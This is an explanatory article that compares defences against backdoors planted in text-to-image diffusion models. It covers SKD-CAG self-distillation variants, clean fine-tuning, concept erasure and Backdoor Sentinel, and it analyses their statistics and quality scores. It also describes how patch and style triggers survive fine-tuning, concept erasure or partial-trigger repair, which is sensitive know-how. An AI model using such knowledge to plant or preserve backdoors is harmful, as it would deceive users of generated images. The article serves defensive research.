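Scattering did best on the patch and blanking did best on the style. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues explain this by what each treatment does to the trigger's attention. Scattering disrupts its location, which matters for a patch, while blanking reduces the attention itself. Here is an example with invented weights, in which scattering spreads the trigger's attention evenly without changing the total:

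| Treatment | Patch trigger, in the corner | Patch trigger, elsewhere | Style trigger, everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Scattering | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Blanking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scattering cuts the patch trigger's weight in the corner from 0.80 to 0.05 but leaves the style trigger's weight at 0.20, because its attention was already spread out. Blanking removes both weights.

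Blanking also fits better with the rest of the attention loss. The weights at each position add up to 1, so if the student copied the teacher's weights for all the other tokens, almost no weight would be left for the trigger. Scattering gives the trigger some weight, which has to come from the other tokens.

Scattering and blanking may be more alike than their names suggest. If the program draws new noise at every training step, the student can't predict it, so it minimises the squared error by matching the noise's average. If that average is zero, the best map for the trigger is blank. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues don't give the average, so it's unclear how far their method scattered the trigger's map rather than blanking it.

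The differences between the two versions are also small enough to be due to chance. If scattering and blanking had the same true rate, Fisher's exact test puts the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed at about 0.5 on the patch (100% for scattering, 98% for blanking) and about 0.1 on the style (85% for scattering, 93% for blanking). The explanation is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

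The random-word version probably failed because an ordinary word still receives a lot of attention. If the random word is "umbrella", the trigger learns that word's attention pattern, so the positions where an umbrella would go still receive the trigger's content. It is unclear why this did less harm to the repair of the style backdoor.

### Why matching attention alone removes nothing

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the two losses. They don't say which backdoor or version of SKD-CAG they used, but the 100% result at $\alpha = 0.5$ matches the result for scattering on the patch.

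| α | Removal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 1 | 0% |

They report using 50 prompts for each value. One yes-or-no judgement per prompt could give 96% (48 clean pictures) or 98% (49), but not 97%, so the first row must come from a different number of pictures or from some kind of averaging.

The last row is clear, though. When $\alpha$ is 1, the loss ignores the noise predictions, and every triggered picture still contained the backdoor's target. The maps determine only where each token acts, so the student can reproduce every map in the loss and still draw the patch.

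The trigger can also affect the picture through the vectors of later words, such as "dog" and "park". Copying the teacher's map for "dog" makes that vector act in the same places as it does in the teacher, but doesn't remove the trigger's information from the vector.

Self-distillation alone, which uses only the prediction loss, removed 97% of patches and 90% of styles, so the prediction loss is evidently responsible for most of the removal. In this experiment, the attention loss mattered more for preserving the rest of the picture.

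### Fine-tuning on clean images

The fine-tuning repair is the simplest in the table. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used the ordinary loss to train the backdoored model on the original pictures, with the trigger in their captions. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. They treat it mainly as a baseline, because a defender usually doesn't have the original pictures.

Training with the ordinary loss removed 81% of styles, against 90% for self-distillation, although it ran for 200 passes through the data instead of 75. One possible reason is that the ordinary loss trains the model to predict the random noise itself. No model can do this perfectly, so each example gives only a rough indication of what to change, and a style may alter the prediction at any one point only slightly. Self-distillation uses the teacher's prediction, which is a steadier target. The difference could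 also be due to chance, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.11.

Zhai and colleagues found in 2023 that this repair works only if the captions contain the trigger. They trained a backdoor with the landscape patch for 4,000 steps, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary pictures in three ways. They used the mean squared error to measure how much the corner of each triggered picture differed from the original patch.

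With ordinary captions, the error was still only 0.068 after 10,000 steps, so the backdoor had survived more than twice as much training as it took to plant. Putting the trigger at random positions in some of the captions weakened the backdoor gradually, while putting it at the beginning, as the attack had, quickly raised the error to the level of a clean model.

This makes sense, because training on captions without the trigger doesn't push the model to change its response to the trigger. The trigger's position probably matters because the trigger can't affect the text encoder's vectors for the words before it. When the trigger is in the middle of a caption, the denoiser therefore receives different vectors from those it received during the attack.

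Later attacks also survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) plants several object backdoors in one model. Fine-tuning weakened these backdoors gradually rather than erasing them at once, and training a small LoRA add-on weakened them less than retraining all the weights. Chen and colleagues found that their meaning-based backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time after either kind of fine-tuning on clean data.

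Zhai and colleagues ran their tests only on a patch backdoor, so their results don't show whether a style backdoor would last as long under ordinary fine-tuning. It might, since the captions would again lack the trigger.

### Concept erasure

Developers use concept erasure to stop a model from drawing something it has learned, such as nudity or a living artist's style. The version in the table comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs no pictures, only a short description of the concept, $c$. The program trains the denoiser to produce

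$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big],$$

where $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ is a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $x_t$ is a partly denoised image, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The term without $c$ is the prediction for an empty prompt. The bracket is the difference the concept makes, and the formula moves the prediction the opposite way. If the frozen copy predicts 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.30 with the concept, then with $\eta=1$ the new target is 0.10.

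To repair a backdoor, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used concept erasure, treating the trigger as the concept to erase. This is cruder than self-distillation because it trains the model to do the opposite of what the trigger does, which can overshoot. SKD-CAG, the self-distillation method, trains the model to behave as if the trigger were absent.

On the patch, longer training didn't help:

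| Passes through the data | Patch removal | Image quality (CLIP-IQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 0.591 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.584 |
| 600 | 13% | 0.588 |

After this repair, the pictures were blurred all over, and most of them still had the patch. The repair also made their quality worse than that of the backdoored model, which had scored 0.650.

Overshooting might explain why erasure did better on the black and white style than on the patch, though nobody has tested this. Suppose the model predicts 0.38 with an empty prompt and 0.30 with the trigger, and that lower values mean less colour. The target becomes 0.46, which should give more colour than normal. A person checking for black and white pictures would count an overly colourful one as clean. Overshooting on a patch would put a different mark in the corner, which would still look wrong.

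Concept erasure could also be used to erase the target instead of the trigger. For a black and white backdoor, this would mean erasing "black and white photo", but a clean model should still make black and white photos when a user asks for them. A good repair would remove the link between the trigger and the style while leaving the style available. A patch backdoor doesn't create this conflict, because users don't need the model to be able to put the attacker's landscape in the corner of an image.

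Erasing the style might not stop the backdoor. Gandikota and colleagues compared two versions of their method. Training only the cross-attention layers removed Van Gogh's style mostly when the prompt named Van Gogh, so a trigger that doesn't name him could still produce the style. Training the other layers removed the style more widely but also removed aspects of it from other artists' work, so using this version against a backdoor could damage harmless styles.

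Even the narrower version has side effects. Gandikota and colleagues saw negligible interference with other styles, but *DuMo* (2025) found more interference using LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look (0 means identical). Erasing Van Gogh this way changed Van Gogh pictures by 0.40 and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.26. The erasure also altered the structure of the Van Gogh pictures, whose content should have stayed the same.

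*Erased but Not Forgotten* shows that a hidden trigger can still make a model generate erased content after direct requests for it have stopped working.

### Is 100% against 93% a real difference?

In their abstract, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report removal accuracy of 100% for pixel backdoors and 93% for style backdoors. These are the best results for each, but they come from different versions of the method. The 100% is for scattering and the 93% is for blanking. A defender who chose one version and used it on both backdoors would see a different gap:

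| Comparison | Patch | Style | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version for each | 100% | 93% | 0.014 |
| Blanking for both | 98% | 93% | 0.17 |
| Self-distillation alone for both | 97% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Scattering for both | 100% | 85% | below 0.001 |

With 100 prompts per backdoor, the main difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the true rates were equal. With blanking, a gap of 5 points or more would arise by chance about one time in six. Reliably detecting a true difference between 98% and 93% would take roughly 300 prompts per backdoor.

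The 0.014 is also too favourable, because the test assumes that the researchers chose the two results in advance. They instead picked the best of several versions using the same scores they then reported, which tends to overstate how well that version will do on new prompts.

The clearest evidence that style backdoors can be harder to remove than pixel backdoors comes from scattering, and fine-tuning shows a similar gap of 16 points. Blanking was the best repair overall, and its results are only weak evidence of any difference between the two types.

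Testing more prompts wouldn't resolve some other uncertainties. The figures appear to come from one backdoored model for each target, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone planted and removed the backdoors again. People judged the pictures, and the paper doesn't explain how they counted one with only some of its colour restored. Black and white was the only style tested, so watercolour and oil painting could give quite different results.

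How much each repair achieved also depends on how often the original backdoors worked, which is unknown. If the style backdoor worked 75.7% of the time before the repair, as in BadT2I's original tests, and 7% afterwards, blanking stopped about 91% of the triggers that would have worked. On the same assumption, concept erasure stopped only 46%, although its removal accuracy was 59%. It would still have done better on the style backdoor than on the patch backdoor, where the equivalent figure is about 18%.

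No other group seems to have repeated the experiment. *Backdoor Sentinel* discusses SKD-CAG but leaves it out of its comparison of repair methods.

### A quality score that misses the missing colour

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used CLIP-IQA to check that each repair preserved image quality. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Patch backdoor | Style backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, before repair | 0.650 | 0.702 |
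| Fine-tuning on clean images | 0.674 | 0.637 |
| Concept erasure | 0.584 | 0.714 |
| Self-distillation alone | 0.693 | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, scattering | 0.689 | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, blanking | 0.707 | 0.716 |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 0.668 | 0.712 |

The model with the working style backdoor scores 0.702, well above the 0.650 of the model with the patch backdoor. It also scores higher than the patch model did after scattering had removed every patch. The score measures how good an image looks, so a good black and white photograph can score well even when the user asked for something else.

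The quality score would also lead a defender to choose the worse of the two style repairs. Concept erasure left 41% of the pictures in black and white but has almost the highest score. Fine-tuning removed far more of the style but scored lower than the unrepaired model.

For the patch, the score rises after the better repairs, presumably because a stray square in the corner makes a picture look worse. But the score doesn't measure faithfulness to the originals, which the attention loss was meant to improve. Self-distillation alone scores slightly higher than scattering, although its pictures were less faithful.

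A better check would compare each picture from the repaired model with the one a clean model generates from the same prompt and starting noise. LPIPS can measure the difference, and Lin and colleagues already use it to compare clean and backdoored models on ordinary prompts. For the black-and-white style, a researcher could simply measure how much colour the pictures contain.

### Repairing with only part of the trigger

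SKD-CAG normally requires the whole trigger, but a search might find only part of it. To test this case on the patch backdoor, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues trained the scattering version with only one of the two words in "New Trigger" and measured removal accuracy again.

| Words used in the repair | Removal accuracy |
|---|---|
| "New Trigger" | 100% |
| "New" | 99% |
| "Trigger" | 95% |

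Retraining with half the trigger worked nearly as well as retraining with all of it. This is encouraging for defenders, but the result may depend on how carefully the attacker planted the backdoor. If "New" alone didn't affect the picture, the student's prediction would already match the teacher's, and the prediction loss would have almost nothing to correct. The attention loss would still apply, but the test of $\alpha$ suggests it can't remove a patch alone. The repair probably worked because each word already partly activated the backdoor.

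BadT2I's phrase triggers behave this way unless the attacker prevents it, as Zhai and colleagues did for "I love diffusion". That precaution might make a repair that uses half the trigger much less effective.

There is no equivalent test for a style. The style repair was less complete even with the full trigger, at 85% for scattering, which leaves less room for further losses.

### Newer repairs that don't need the trigger

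*Backdoor Sentinel* includes a repair that starts from a single suspicious prompt, without finding the trigger inside it. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt by adding details before or after it, which keeps the trigger intact wherever it is. A separate reference model, which needn't have the same design, then draws a clean picture for each version. The backdoored model draws its own, and the training program minimises

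$$L=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c_p)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2+\lambda\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c_p),\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t},t,c_p)\big).$$

Here $c_p$ is the suspicious prompt, and $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ are noisy versions of the clean and backdoored pictures. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures with the trigger in the caption. The second pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart, to disrupt the process that leads to the target. Training uses only the denoising steps that a detector flagged as abnormal. With 50 training steps, the repair takes about three minutes on one A100.

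The table compares this retraining method with two concept-editing methods, REFACT and UCE, which change how the model responds to particular words. The FID scores here compare the model's pictures from clean prompts with those of a clean reference model.

| Repair | Attack success, one-token trigger | FID | Attack success, sentence trigger | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39.3 | 100% | 41.2 |
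| REFACT | 0.5% | 39.4 | 74.5% | 41.2 |
| UCE | 0.8% | 128.5 | 0.1% | 46.7 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0% | 43.5 | 0% | 46.6 |

REFACT works well against the single-token backdoor but leaves most of the sentence backdoor in place. UCE stops both, but ruins ordinary pictures when the trigger is a token with no clear meaning. T2IShield's repair, which edits the trigger to mean an empty string, seems to carry a similar risk. On object backdoors, Lin and colleagues found that this repair reduced both attack success and the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero.

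The new repair also worked when the prompt contained up to five copies of the one-token trigger. With five copies, about 0.1% of pictures still showed the target. But unlike SKD-CAG, the repair needs a second model that doesn't share the backdoor.

These BadT2I results are almost certainly for backdoors that insert patches, because *Backdoor Sentinel* describes the targets as occupying a limited region of the picture. The other attacks in its repair tests replace objects, so the tests appear to include no style backdoors.

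A style backdoor could be harder for this method to remove. For BadT2I, the program retrains the model only on the first fifth of the denoising steps. Doing the same for an oil-painting backdoor might restore the colour but leave some of the texture if the brushstrokes form later. The result depends on which steps the detector flags for a style backdoor.
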